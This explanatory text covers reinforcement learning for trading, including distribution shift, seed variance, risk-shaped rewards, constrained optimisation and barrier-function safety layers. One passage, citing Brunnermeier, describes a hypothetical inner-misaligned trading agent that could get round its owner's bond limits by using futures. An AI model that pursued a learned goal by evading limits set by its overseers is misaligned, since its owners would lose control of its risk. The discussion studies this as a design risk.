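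One possible cause is that the network produces 104 numbers a day and PPO assigns credit to all of them, although only the shares with the fifteen highest numbers enter the portfolio. When the researchers restricted credit to those fifteen, five of eight runs ended above their starting score on the training data, but the other three ended far below it.

An agent may trade in a market that differs from the one it learned from, a problem known as distribution shift. In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained PPO agents on American shares in 2023 and 2024. Their average Sharpe ratio was 0.01 during the tariff shock of early 2025 and 0.81 in the calmer second half of the year. Adding information that a language model had extracted from news raised the ratio to 1.00 in the calmer period but lowered it to −0.41 during the shock. This information had helped to predict returns in earlier tests,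 but the agents could not exploit it during the shock. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) compared a learned hedging policy with the standard Black-Scholes formula. In one run, the policy's reward was 1.4 higher than the formula's in 2021 and 3.2 lower in 2022.

### The dilemma of retraining

Retraining can help an agent adapt to distribution shift, but the faster it adapts, the less weight it gives to older data. If an agent updates its estimate of the return on shares every day with a learning rate of 0.01, a crash 250 trading days ago keeps only 8 per cent of its original weight. A rate of 0.001 preserves 78 per cent, but then a month in a new kind of market contributes only 2 per cent of the estimate.

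Training a neural network on calm days can overwrite what the agent learned in a crisis, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A table could avoid this by keeping a separate entry for crises. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the problem in three types of agent that learned a series of parking tasks. Mixing the tasks during training worked better than teaching them one after another, and replaying old experience delayed the forgetting. Freezing the parameters for old tasks can prevent forgetting completely, but the network then has to grow with each new task. A trading agent also isn't told when one kind of market ends and another begins. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) notes that a system that is slow to detect such changes will keep using the wrong policy,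 while one that reacts quickly may switch needlessly.

Wang and Zhang tested agents on prices from 2019 and 2020, retraining them on all earlier data before each part of the test period. Retraining raised PPO's annual return from 27.9 to 32.2 per cent but cut the return of DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, from 55.5 to 29.8 per cent. The return of TD3, a version of DDPG that uses the smaller of two value estimates to limit overestimation, stayed at about 42 per cent. Wang and Zhang suspect that DDPG's settings suited the first training period but not the later ones. They did not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so some of these differences may be luck.

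### Learning the wrong goal from a one-sided history

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a hypothetical system trained to maximise risk-adjusted returns during decades of falling interest rates. Falling rates raise bond prices, and long-duration bonds gain most. A bond with a duration of ten years gains about 10 per cent when rates fall by one percentage point. Holding long-duration bonds would have served the system's objective throughout training, so it might learn to hold them as a goal in itself. When rates rise, it would pursue that goal competently and lose money.

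Brunnermeier calls this inner misalignment, meaning that a system learns a different objective from the one used to train it. A much simpler policy that always buys long bonds would suffer the same loss without any goal. But a capable agent that did have the goal could be harder to control, because it might use futures to get the same exposure if its owner limited its bond holdings.

More training on the same history would not help, because pursuing either goal earns the same reward there. A penalty for drawdowns would not help much if the bonds had performed well without large losses. The agent needs examples in which the goals conflict, such as periods or simulations with rising rates. Removing drift from the simulated prices, as Buehler and colleagues did, would also take away the reward for just holding bonds.

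### How much results vary between training runs

A random seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, including the network's initial parameters and the agent's exploration. If results depend heavily on the seed, a firm that trains only one agent has little idea whether its performance is typical of the training method.

Lin and colleagues trained their 100 agents with identical settings but different seeds. Between January 2025 and July 2026, buying all 103 shares and holding them returned 240 per cent. The median agent returned 190 per cent, 29 agents beat buying and holding, and the best returned 2,222 per cent. Five runs with the same seed still ranged from 83 percentage points below buying and holding to 307 above. The graphics processor can add numbers in a different order each time, which can slightly change how the result is rounded. Lin and colleagues suggest that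 this tiny difference may change which share the agent buys, and so everything it learns afterwards.

Other studies found very different amounts of variation between runs. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trained portfolio agents with 21 seeds. Li, Liu and Liu (2026), in *AI Trading's Alpha Singularity*, used PPO to search for trading formulas as a comparison for their own system. In the table, the figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

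| Study | Test period | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | January 2025 to July 2026 | Median return 190%; 29 of 100 runs beat buying and holding |
| Yang | First half of 2025 | Sharpe ratio 0.01 ± 0.62 over 5 runs |
| *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* | 2019 to 2023 | Sharpe ratio 0.92 ± 0.10 over 21 runs |
| Li and colleagues | 91 days in 2026 | Sharpe ratio 1.33 with a favourable seed, −0.76 on average |

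The lengths of the test periods probably explain part of the difference, because luck averages out more over five years than over six months. A wide spread of returns also does not prove that the policies differ greatly. Lin and colleagues drew 200 random portfolios that traded as much as their agents, and the median return was again about 189 per cent. Pairs of imitation networks that started from the same parameters shared nearly fourteen of their fifteen holdings on an average day, yet their returns differed by as much as 311 percentage points.

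Stable training does not guarantee stable trading. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) reports nine PPO runs whose training errors settled in similar ways. This is evidence that PPO does not always behave erratically on market data, but agents with similar training errors can still make different trades. Results can also change within a run. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026), the Sharpe ratio of one type of agent swung widely from one pass through the data to the next, so the result depended on when training stopped.

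Comparisons based on only a few training runs are unreliable because results vary with the random seed. In Yang's first test period, the news features appeared to lower the Sharpe ratio by 0.42, but with five runs and standard deviations above 0.6, that gap could easily arise by chance. Li and colleagues report a Sharpe ratio of 1.87 for their own system from a single run. The problem also occurs outside finance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites research on Atari games in which comparisons based on five runs per game found false improvements more than half the time. Picking the run with the best past results does not solve the problem, because it invites overfitting.

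### What risk limits can and cannot cure

A risk limit can stop a badly trained agent from losing everything, but it cannot give the agent an advantage that training failed to find. For Lin and colleagues' agents, trading costs exceeded the gains from choosing shares by about 3.3 per cent over 250 days. Halving every position would roughly halve that shortfall but not turn it into a profit.

Limits can make learning somewhat easier. Qin and colleagues argue that high leverage makes rewards fluctuate so much that training has difficulty converging. A cap on leverage would reduce these swings, but it would also shrink the profits the agent is trying to detect. A limit that the agent has to learn is less dependable than a fixed cap on its orders, because the agent must estimate its future losses from the same noisy and incomplete history.

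Risk-averse Q-learning changes the update so that bad surprises count for more than good ones. Leaving later rewards aside, ordinary Q-learning gives the same value to an order that always earns 1 and one that earns 101 or loses 99 with equal probability. If bad surprises count double, the risky order's estimated value Q settles where 101 − Q = 2 × (Q + 99), at about −32, and the agent chooses the safe order, but only if it has experienced the loss.

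RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute, combined this idea with an ensemble, meaning several sets of estimates trained in parallel. Its agent, RA2-Q, avoids orders on which the sets disagree. Borealis then trained a second version, RA3-Q, against an opponent that tried to make its results worse and more variable. In a simulated market containing such an opponent, RA3-Q had a Sharpe ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.53 for RA2-Q. The test favoured RA3-Q because the opponent came from its own training. With random traders instead, RA3-Q's ratio was 1.07 and RA2-Q's was 0.95. Disagreement helps to flag uncertainty, but every member of an ensemble trained on falling interest rates could agree on the same bad trade.

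FineFT therefore also checks whether the market looks familiar. It trains a group of Q-learning agents that come to specialise in different market conditions, and separate networks that measure how closely recent data resemble each condition. If nothing matches well, a cautious rule takes over, which opens no new positions and closes the current one if its drawdown exceeds 5 per cent.

Qin and colleagues tested FineFT on the last six months of a two-year cryptocurrency dataset, using leverage of 5. On futures on BNB, a cryptocurrency that fell during the test, an ordinary ensemble lost 65 per cent and a risk-averse agent lost 69 per cent, while FineFT gained 84 per cent. On Bitcoin futures, FineFT had a maximum drawdown of 24 per cent, against 59 per cent for the ordinary ensemble. But on a third currency, DOT, FineFT gained only 18 per cent, while a rival without the familiarity check gained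 220 per cent. Much of the protection on Bitcoin probably came from making fewer new bets, because FineFT used its cautious rule for most of that test.

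## Theory: putting risk into the reward or the training problem

FineFT's cautious rule restrains the agent when it trades but does not change the agent's objective. A designer can also include risk in training, either by subtracting a risk penalty from the reward or by setting a risk limit that the learned policy should meet.

### Penalties for costs, variance and drawdown

The agent in Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, an early paper on the subject, trades a single asset. Its position $F_t$ is 1 if it owns the asset, 0 if it is out of the market and −1 if it is short, meaning that it profits when the price falls. Its reward is approximately

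$$R_t = r^f_t + F_{t-1}\,(r_t - r^f_t) - \delta\,|F_t - F_{t-1}|$$

where $r_t$ is the asset's return, $r^f_t$ is the safe return and $\delta$ is the cost of trading. At a cost of 0.5 per cent, switching from 1 to −1 costs 1 per cent, while staying at −1 costs nothing. The agent therefore has to observe its own position as well as the market. The cost term discourages needless trading, but it does little to discourage large bets.

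A variance penalty does. If $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\beta$ is the price of risk, the shaped reward is

$$r_t - \beta\,(r_t - \bar r)^2$$

With $\beta$ at 0.01, the order described earlier that always earns 1 still has an average reward of 1, but the one that earns 101 or loses 99 with equal probability now has an average reward of 1 − 0.01 × 100² = −99.

Penalties for drawdown come in two forms. Let $D_t$ be the drawdown after period $t$. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* subtracts $0.1\,D_t^2$ from the reward every day, so an account that falls by 10 per cent and stays there is penalised every day until it recovers. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* penalises only increases in drawdown, in proportion to $\max(0, D_t - D_{t-1})^2$, so the same account is penalised only while it is falling.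 Because the increase is squared, a drawdown that deepens by 10 points in one day incurs ten times the total penalty of one that deepens by a point a day for ten days.

The size of the penalty matters as much as its form. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* multiplies each day's gain, as a share of the starting account, by 0.0001. Taken literally, these settings make one day at a 10 per cent drawdown cancel the reward for a gain of ten times the starting account. Holding cash would be hard to beat under such a reward. With a much smaller penalty, the agent might ignore drawdowns.

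*PPO-HRAP* multiplies its base drawdown penalty by $1 + \alpha z_t$, where $z_t$ measures how far the VIX is above its recent average. This makes the agent take less risk once a crisis has begun. But the penalty is lowest when markets are unusually calm, so it does the least to stop the agent from building up a position just before a crash that comes without warning.

Adding more penalties does not reliably help. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, trained seven agents to trade euros against dollars, starting with a reward for profit alone and adding components until the reward had eleven. The Sharpe ratio fell from 0.41 with profit alone to 0.24 after the first addition, rose to 0.69, fell to 0.41 and ended at 0.77 with the full set. The maximum drawdown fell from 10.5 to 2.3 per cent, though not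 steadily. Saidd used one random seed and measured the results on the training data, so they may reflect luck and overfitting as much as the rewards.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, whereas an agent needs a reward after every trade. Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio measures how much the latest return changes the ratio. The agent keeps a moving average $A$ of its returns and another, $B$, of its squared returns:

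$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t - A_{t-1}), \qquad B_t = B_{t-1} + \eta\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})$$

A small $\eta$ means that the averages move slowly. The Sharpe ratio is then roughly $A/\sqrt{B-A^2}$, and the latest return changes it by about $\eta D_t$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2026) gives the reward in full (this $D_t$ is not the drawdown):

$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}\,(R_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}\,(R_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

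Suppose returns have averaged 1 per cent with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. In percentage units, $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 26. A return of 5 per cent earns a reward of 0.84, and a loss of 5 per cent earns −1.24. With $\eta$ at 0.01, the gain would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.200 to about 0.208.

The formula inherits the Sharpe ratio's penalty on unusually large gains. In this example, the reward peaks at a return of 26 per cent and then declines. A gain of 60 per cent gives a reward of −2.0, lower than the reward for a 5 per cent loss.

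A losing streak has a more dangerous effect, because a negative $A$ reverses the sign of the second part of the numerator. If returns have averaged −1 per cent, a bet that wins or loses 10 per cent with equal probability earns an average reward of 0.50, while a return of zero earns 0.10. If they have averaged +1 per cent, the bet earns −0.50 and the zero return earns −0.10. The immediate reward favours more risk after losses, the same incentive that Goetzmann and colleagues found for human managers.

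*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also tries replacing the standard deviation with downside deviation, which counts only losses, so larger gains always earn a larger reward. But with a downside deviation of 5 per cent and an average return of −1 per cent, the even bet still earns 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a return of zero, so the incentive to gamble after losses remains.

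Moody and Saffell trained their agent on the differential Sharpe ratio and tested it on American shares and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994. It achieved an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.34 for holding the shares. They did not report results for the same agent trained on profit alone, so the test cannot show how much the reward contributed.

### Steady profits and a predictable total

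Two strategies can have equally predictable total profits but very different risks along the way. Suppose one earns 1 every month, and the other alternates between earning 11 and losing 9. After a year both have earned exactly 12, so the variance of total profit is zero for each. A bank would still prefer the first, because with the second it might have to meet margin calls after the losing months.

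Bisi and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, therefore proposed penalising the variation of individual rewards. Their measure, reward volatility, is the expected squared distance of each reward from the average reward per period, $J$. Added up over time, it is

$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\,(r_t - J)^2\right]$$

For the steady strategy this is zero, and for the alternating one each month contributes 100 before discounting. Reducing reward volatility also limits the variance of the total, because for a fixed number of periods that variance cannot exceed $\nu^2$ times the sum of the discount factors.

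Steady rewards are a poor target for some tasks. *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* (Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must sell a large block of shares. Its first sales push down the price of everything it still holds, so the largest losses come early. Even if the losses in three periods were certain to be 8, 3 and 1, reward volatility, the sum of squared deviations from the mean loss of 4, would be 16 + 1 + 9 = 26. An agent trained to reduce this volatility might delay its sales just to spread the losses more evenly.

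Their remedy, developed at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, compares each reward with the average for its own period, which makes the risk in this example zero. The method squares each reward's distance from that average, which still penalises lucky gains, so they also describe a version whose penalty grows less steeply once a gain passes a threshold. They tested the method on small problems, one of them financial.

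### Penalties that leave the best policy unchanged

Risk penalties are meant to change which policy is best. Much of the theory of reward shaping has the opposite aim, which is to speed up learning without altering the answer. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to guarantee this. The designer chooses a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, for every state, and adds to the reward

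$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long run each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$, the potential of the starting state. The agent cannot change where it started, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that only additions of this form carry the guarantee for every problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain the intuition for the case without discounting: an agent that goes round in a circle must not collect any extra reward on the way.

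Suppose a designer sets the potential to minus the drawdown and ignores discounting. The agent loses 10 points of reward when the account falls 10 per cent below its peak, and regains all 10 when the account returns to the peak. This might help the agent to learn sooner which trades are bad, but an agent rewarded for profit should still stake everything on the 60/40 coin. The penalty in *PPO-HRAP* can change the best policy, because it reduces the reward when a drawdown deepens and does not restore it when the account recovers. Saidd argues that penalties for drawdown, overtrading and the use of margin can also change the best policy, and concludes that designers have to test the effect of each one.

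### Setting a limit and letting training find the price

Few designers know how much profit a point of drawdown is worth, but many could name the largest drawdown they would accept. A constrained Markov decision process allows for this by giving the agent a cost at every step as well as a reward. The task is then

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_C$ is the expected total cost and $d$ is the limit. For a trader, the cost could be 1 whenever leverage exceeds 3, and $d$ would limit how often this happens on average.

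The most common way to train such an agent turns the limit back into a penalty. It uses the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. The computer updates the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, then runs the policy and measures its average cost. If the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ goes up, and if it is below, $\lambda$ comes down, though never below zero. Then the cycle repeats.

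For example, with the 60/40 coin, a stake of a fraction $f$ of the account has an expected gain of $0.2f$ and a variance of $0.96f^2$. If the designer caps the variance of each round at 0.04, the largest permitted stake is $\sqrt{0.04/0.96}$, or about 20.4 per cent. The agent chooses this stake when $\lambda = 0.2/(2 \times 0.96 \times 0.204)$, or about 0.51.

Training has to find that number. With $\lambda$ at zero, the agent stakes everything and the variance is 0.96. If each adjustment raises $\lambda$ by half the excess variance, the first takes $\lambda$ to 0.46, which cuts the stake to 22.6 per cent and the variance to 0.049. Later adjustments are smaller because the remaining excess is small, and $\lambda$ needs about 25 more to get within 1 per cent of 0.51. The stake stays above the limit throughout, so Lagrangian training should be done in a simulator.

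The mathematics of constraints does not determine where the designer should set them. The stake of 20.4 per cent in this example is close to the Kelly stake of 20 per cent only because of the cap chosen. A cap of 0.16 would allow a stake of 40.8 per cent, at which a typical account slowly shrinks.

A fixed penalty of 0.51 times the variance, using the multiplier found in training, would lead to the same stake. The two approaches differ when conditions change. If the agent comes to believe that the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the fixed penalty lets it raise its stake to 47 per cent, and the variance reaches more than four times the old cap. With the limit, the stake rises only to 21.8 per cent. If the better odds are real, the limit gives up a lot of growth, since the Kelly stake is now 40 per cent. But agents that search for profit tend to overestimate their advantage, and a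 limit stops that error from increasing the variance.

The multiplier does not always converge. Suppose the designer limits the average stake to 50 per cent instead of the variance. The gain and the penalty are now both proportional to the stake, so the agent stakes everything when $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and nothing when it is above. The multiplier keeps crossing 0.2, so the agent keeps switching between the two. Its average stake over time can be exactly 50 per cent even though it bets its whole account every other round.

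*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes an alternative called constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO estimates the cost after each update before making it, and only makes updates that keep this estimate within the limit and the new policy close to the previous one. This bounds how far the true cost can exceed the limit during training, but the bound does not account for errors in the estimates.

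### Limits on the worst cases

An ordinary CMDP limits only the average cost. Suppose the limit on average drawdown is 5 per cent, and an agent loses everything in 5 runs out of 100 and has no drawdown in the other 95. Its average drawdown is 5 per cent, so it meets the limit. Lagrangian training would not raise the multiplier, because it responds only to the average. Discounting the costs weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.95 per period, losing everything in period 60 counts as a loss of less than 5 per cent. Average limits are suitable for costs such as fees, which do little harm individually.

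A probability constraint requires that the total cost $C$ exceed a level $\ell$ in no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of runs:

$$\Pr(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$$

A limit on how often drawdown exceeds a threshold is the same as a limit on value at risk. A requirement that no more than 2 per cent of runs have a drawdown above 20 per cent would rule out the agent that fails in 5 per cent of runs, but a 5 per cent limit would allow it.

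A CVaR constraint also takes into account how bad the worst cases are. For the worst share $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon = \min_{\eta}\left(\eta + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\right)$$

In the ten monthly returns used earlier, the best $\eta$ for the worst fifth is the VaR of 2 per cent. The two worst losses, 10 and 4 per cent, exceed it by 8 and 2 points, which averages 1 point over the ten months, so CVaR is 2 + 1/0.2 = 7 per cent, as before. The formula is useful in training because, for any given $\eta$, it turns a measure of the worst cases into an expected cost that the agent can learn. For the agent that loses everything in 5 runs out of 100, CVaR at the 5 per cent level is 100 per cent.

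Both constraints are hard to estimate when the violations they are meant to prevent are rare. If 2 per cent of runs break the limit, a batch of 100 runs contains about two examples. Tangri and Calliess, at the University of Oxford, instead use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of an extreme cost using only its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. An agent satisfies their constraint if $\mu$ is no higher than $\ell$ and

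$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - 1\right)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2$$

For a 2 per cent chance, the bracketed term on the left is 49, so the limit must be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost. If costs were normally distributed, about two would be enough. The advantage is that every run with a cost helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation.

Their algorithm, Canary, enforces this constraint. They compared it with four others on three non-financial tasks. A four-legged robot had to walk on a limited battery, a robot had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and an agent had to cross a grid with icy squares. The table shows the percentage of 30 training runs in which the chance of breaking the limit averaged 2 per cent or less over the second half of training, followed by the average reward.

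| Method | Walking | Avoiding hazards | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 0%; 1,321 | 0%; 69.0 | 0%; 1.00 |
| Probability limit (CPO) | 0%; 203 | 0%; 12.1 | 7%; 0.96 |
| CVaR limit with a multiplier | 3%; 48 | 47%; 7.3 | 0%; 1.00 |
| CVaR limit with restricted updates | 0%; 123 | 87%; 6.4 | 53%; 0.93 |
| Canary | 100%; 81 | 87%; 4.0 | 87%; 0.67 |

Canary was the most reliable overall, but it gave up a lot of reward. On the walking task it had only a 0.2 per cent chance of breaking the limit, a tenth of the chance allowed, and it earned less than half as much reward as CPO, which broke the limit 3 per cent of the time.

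Tangri and Calliess also calculated that a normal distribution would have understated Canary's chance of breaking the limit on that task by a factor of about two million. A designer who assumed normally distributed trading losses could make a similar error.

However, Cantelli's inequality holds for the true mean and standard deviation, and the agent has only estimates of them. The insurance seller described earlier has no losses in a sample without a crash, so it would easily pass Canary's test.

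Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured how far the worst runs can exceed a limit on average cost. They trained simulated robots with a limit of 25 and calculated the average cost of the worst tenth of runs. On one navigation task, CPO's average cost was 19 across all runs but 139 across the worst tenth. CPO also barely performed the task. Its reward was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three other methods whose average costs exceeded the limit.

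Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter methods, including CVaR constraints, in 38 training runs on two navigation tasks. The reward fell towards zero before the worst cases came within the limit. But on tasks where robots had to run below a set speed, several methods kept the worst cases within the limit and still earned high rewards. They suggest that the difference lies in whether a robot can reliably succeed and stay safe in the same attempt. However, they controlled the worst cases only on running tasks, so something else about those tasks might be responsible.

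None of these experiments involved trading, but the suggested explanation has a plausible counterpart there. If an agent profits only from the premium for bearing crash risk, a strict limit on its worst losses will remove most of that profit. An agent that can predict prices has more to gain from staying in the market with smaller positions.

### Meeting a VaR limit and losing more

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, studied investors who invest optimally under a VaR limit. They found that these investors often take more risk than investors without a limit and lose more when losses occur, because a VaR limit controls how often large losses happen but not their size.

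An invented example shows the effect. An investor has 100 and faces three possible outcomes for the year. For each outcome, the investor can buy claims that each pay 1 if that outcome occurs. The VaR limit caps the probability of losing money at 5 per cent, and the account cannot fall below zero.

| | Good year (70%) | Bad year (26%) | Crash (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a claim | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
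| Logarithmic reward, no limit | 112.9 | 86.7 | 50.0 |
| Logarithmic reward, VaR limit | 106.8 | 100.0 | 47.3 |
| Expected profit, no limit | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected profit, VaR limit | 112.9 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Expected profit, CVaR limit | 106.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 |

The limit forces the investor with a logarithmic reward to avoid a loss in the bad year. The investor pays for this protection partly by holding fewer claims on the crash, which the limit does not cover, so the account ends a crash year with 47.3 instead of 50.

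For an agent that maximises expected profit, the same limit helps by cutting the chance of losing everything from 30 to 4 per cent. But the agent has no reason to keep any money for the crash. The last row replaces the VaR limit with a limit of 10 on the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases. The agent then loses only 10 in either a bad year or a crash.

Basak and Shapiro likewise recommend a limit based on the expected size of losses. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) reply that the problem with VaR is less severe when prices can jump suddenly. In their model, the risk of jumps leads the investor to protect the portfolio in bad outcomes as well. A learning agent could respond this way only if its training data or simulator contained such jumps.

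### When a limit on expected shortfall fails

The CVaR limit works in the table because the market offers only one kind of crash, and claims on it cost just twice their expected payout. John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo have shown that limits on expected shortfall (another name for CVaR) can fail completely for a trader with limited liability, who keeps the profits but does not pay for losses beyond a certain point.

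Suppose the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases may not exceed 10, and the trader breaks even except when one rare event occurs. If the event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the trader can lose up to 500 when it happens, because 500 × 0.001 / 0.05 = 10. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the limit rises to 50,000. The expected loss is 0.5 either way, but buyers tend to pay more, relative to the expected payout, for insurance against rarer disasters. If they pay 3 times the expected payout for the first event and 30 times for the second, a trader selling the insurance collects 1.5 for the first and 15 for the second.

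In the standard option-pricing model, the price of insurance against a market fall, relative to its expected payout, grows without limit as the fall becomes more extreme. By selling insurance against ever rarer falls, the trader can collect as much money as it likes and spend it on bets that might make a large profit. The expected-shortfall limit therefore does not restrain the trader.

Real markets make this harder. Buyers of insurance want to know that the seller can pay, so brokers and exchanges demand margin, which stops a small account from promising 50,000. The trader must also be indifferent to very large losses. A learning agent can become indifferent by accident if its training run ends when the account reaches zero, because the remaining debt never affects its reward. Clipping large negative rewards to make training more stable, as Saidd does, can have a similar effect. A designer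 can avoid this by counting the whole loss in the agent's reward.

Armstrong and Brigo propose a limit based on a risk-averse manager's utility function, which gives large losses more than proportional weight. To illustrate, the expected squared loss is 250 for the 1-in-1,000 event and 25,000 for the 1-in-100,000 event, so a limit on it would rule out the second position long before the first. Canary's constraint also depends on squared costs, so it would have the same effect. Both remedies still require a model that includes the rare event and gives it roughly the right probability, whereas a cap on the number of options the agent may sell does not.

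## Hard limits on each order: safety layers and what they guarantee

A cap on the number of options an agent may sell is a simple safety layer. It applies to every order, whereas Lagrangian and CVaR training limit averages over many runs.

### From blocking orders to adjusting them

Action masking removes forbidden orders from the agent's choices. Suppose a Q-learning trader holds 95 units, may hold at most 100, and can buy 1, 5 or 10 at a time. The mask removes the 10-unit order, so the agent chooses the best of the others, even if its Q-table values the 10-unit order most. The mask must also apply when the agent updates its table. Otherwise, the highest value in the next state may belong to a forbidden order, which inflates the value of every order that leads to that state.

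Masking requires a list of possible orders. If an agent chooses position sizes on a continuous scale, a designer can clip them instead, so that a requested position of 70 becomes 50 when the cap is 50. But clipping each asset's position separately does not enforce a limit on the total across assets.

Projection can enforce several limits at once by finding the allowed order closest to the proposed one. If an agent wants 60 shares of one stock and 30 of another, and the total may not exceed 50, the closest allowed pair is 40 and 10. This is the smallest change by squared distance, but it turns a two-to-one mix into a four-to-one mix. Scaling both down to about 33 and 17 would keep the mix.

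Control barrier functions, which come from control engineering, apply projection to limits on what happens next. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ that is zero or more whenever the state $x$ is safe, such as the permitted drawdown minus the current one. The layer allows an order only if its forecast of the next state satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use up. If the agent starts in a safe state and the forecasts are right, $h$ never falls below zero. To change the agent's proposal $\hat u$ as little as possible, the layer solves

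$$\min_u \|u-\hat u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the barrier condition and any other limits.}$$

When the limits are linear in the order, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve very quickly if it is small.

### A barrier against drawdown

Suppose an account peaked at 100, now stands at 94, and may fall at most 10 per cent below its peak. The floor is 90, which leaves a cushion of 4. If a risky position can lose at most 8 per cent in one step, the largest safe position is 4 / 0.08 = 50, and the other 44 stays in cash. In general, for an account $V$ with peak $P$, drawdown limit $d$ and worst one-step loss $\ell$, the position $x$ must satisfy

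$$x \le \frac{V-(1-d)P}{\ell}$$

Hsieh (2026) proves in *On Control of Drawdown* that an order respects the limit for every return in an assumed set if and only if the worst loss plus trading costs does not exceed the cushion. With a cushion of 4, a worst loss of 8 per cent and costs of 0.5 per cent of the position, the largest safe position would be 4 / 0.085, or about 47. The proof depends only on the assumed set of returns, not on their probabilities.

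If the price instead gaps down by 15 per cent overnight, the agent cannot sell on the way down. The position of 50 loses 7.5, the account falls to 86.5, and the drawdown is 13.5 per cent. The theorem still holds, but the designer assumed too small a worst move. If the designer had assumed 15 per cent, the largest allowed position would have been 26.7 and the account would have fallen only to 90.

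The position of 50 corresponds to $\alpha = 1$, which lets the agent risk the whole cushion in one step. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent may risk only 0.4, so its largest position is 5, and the price would have to fall 80 per cent in one step to break the limit. But the agent also earns only a tenth as much when the price rises.

A designer can instead limit the probability of a breach. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives bounds on this probability for normally distributed disturbances, and notes that similar bounds exist for some other distributions. If daily returns were normal with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a fall of more than 8 per cent would occur about once in 32,000 trading days, and one of 15 per cent practically never. Real prices fall this far much more often, so a safety layer that assumed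 normal returns would allow positions that are too large.

The drawdown rule has awkward consequences even when the assumed worst move is right. At a new peak of 100, the cushion is 10 and the rule allows a position of 125, so it permits leverage. If the account falls to 90, the cushion is zero and the agent cannot take any more risk. It can then never trade again unless its cash earns interest or somebody resets the peak.

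Losses on short positions are harder to limit, because a share's price can more than double, making the loss larger than the initial value of the position. With several assets, the simplest version of Hsieh's condition gives each one its own range of returns and adds up the worst losses as if they happened together, so it ignores any reduction in risk from hedging.

Still, adjusting the position to the cushion is better than always investing the same fraction. To stay within the same limit through ten worst-case losses in a row, an agent using a fixed fraction could invest only 13 per cent of its account. The cushion rule lets it start with much more and cut back after losses. Hsieh proves that, if returns in different periods are independent, the best cushion rule has at least as high an expected return as any fixed fraction that respects the limit.

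### A volatility limit for portfolio agents

In *Combining Reinforcement Learning and Barrier Functions for Adaptive Risk Management*, Li, Huang and Tam (2023) describe what they believe was the first use of barrier functions with reinforcement learning in finance. Their system, RiPO, combines a TD3 agent with a controller that limits the portfolio's volatility instead of its drawdown. The barrier function is the highest acceptable volatility minus the volatility estimated from the last 21 days of returns. Because volatility involves a square root, the controller solves a second-order cone program, which is more general than a quadratic program.

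The controller chooses the adjustment with the highest forecast profit among those that meet the limit, rather than looking for the closest allowed portfolio. It predicts prices with a moving average, so a bad forecast can lead the controller itself to make a poor trade.

Two more rules make the system flexible. One lowers the volatility limit after a few days of poor returns and raises it after good ones. The other applies only part of the controller's correction, and applies more of it after losses. Because of the second rule, the final portfolio can exceed the limit even when the controller has found a portfolio that meets it.

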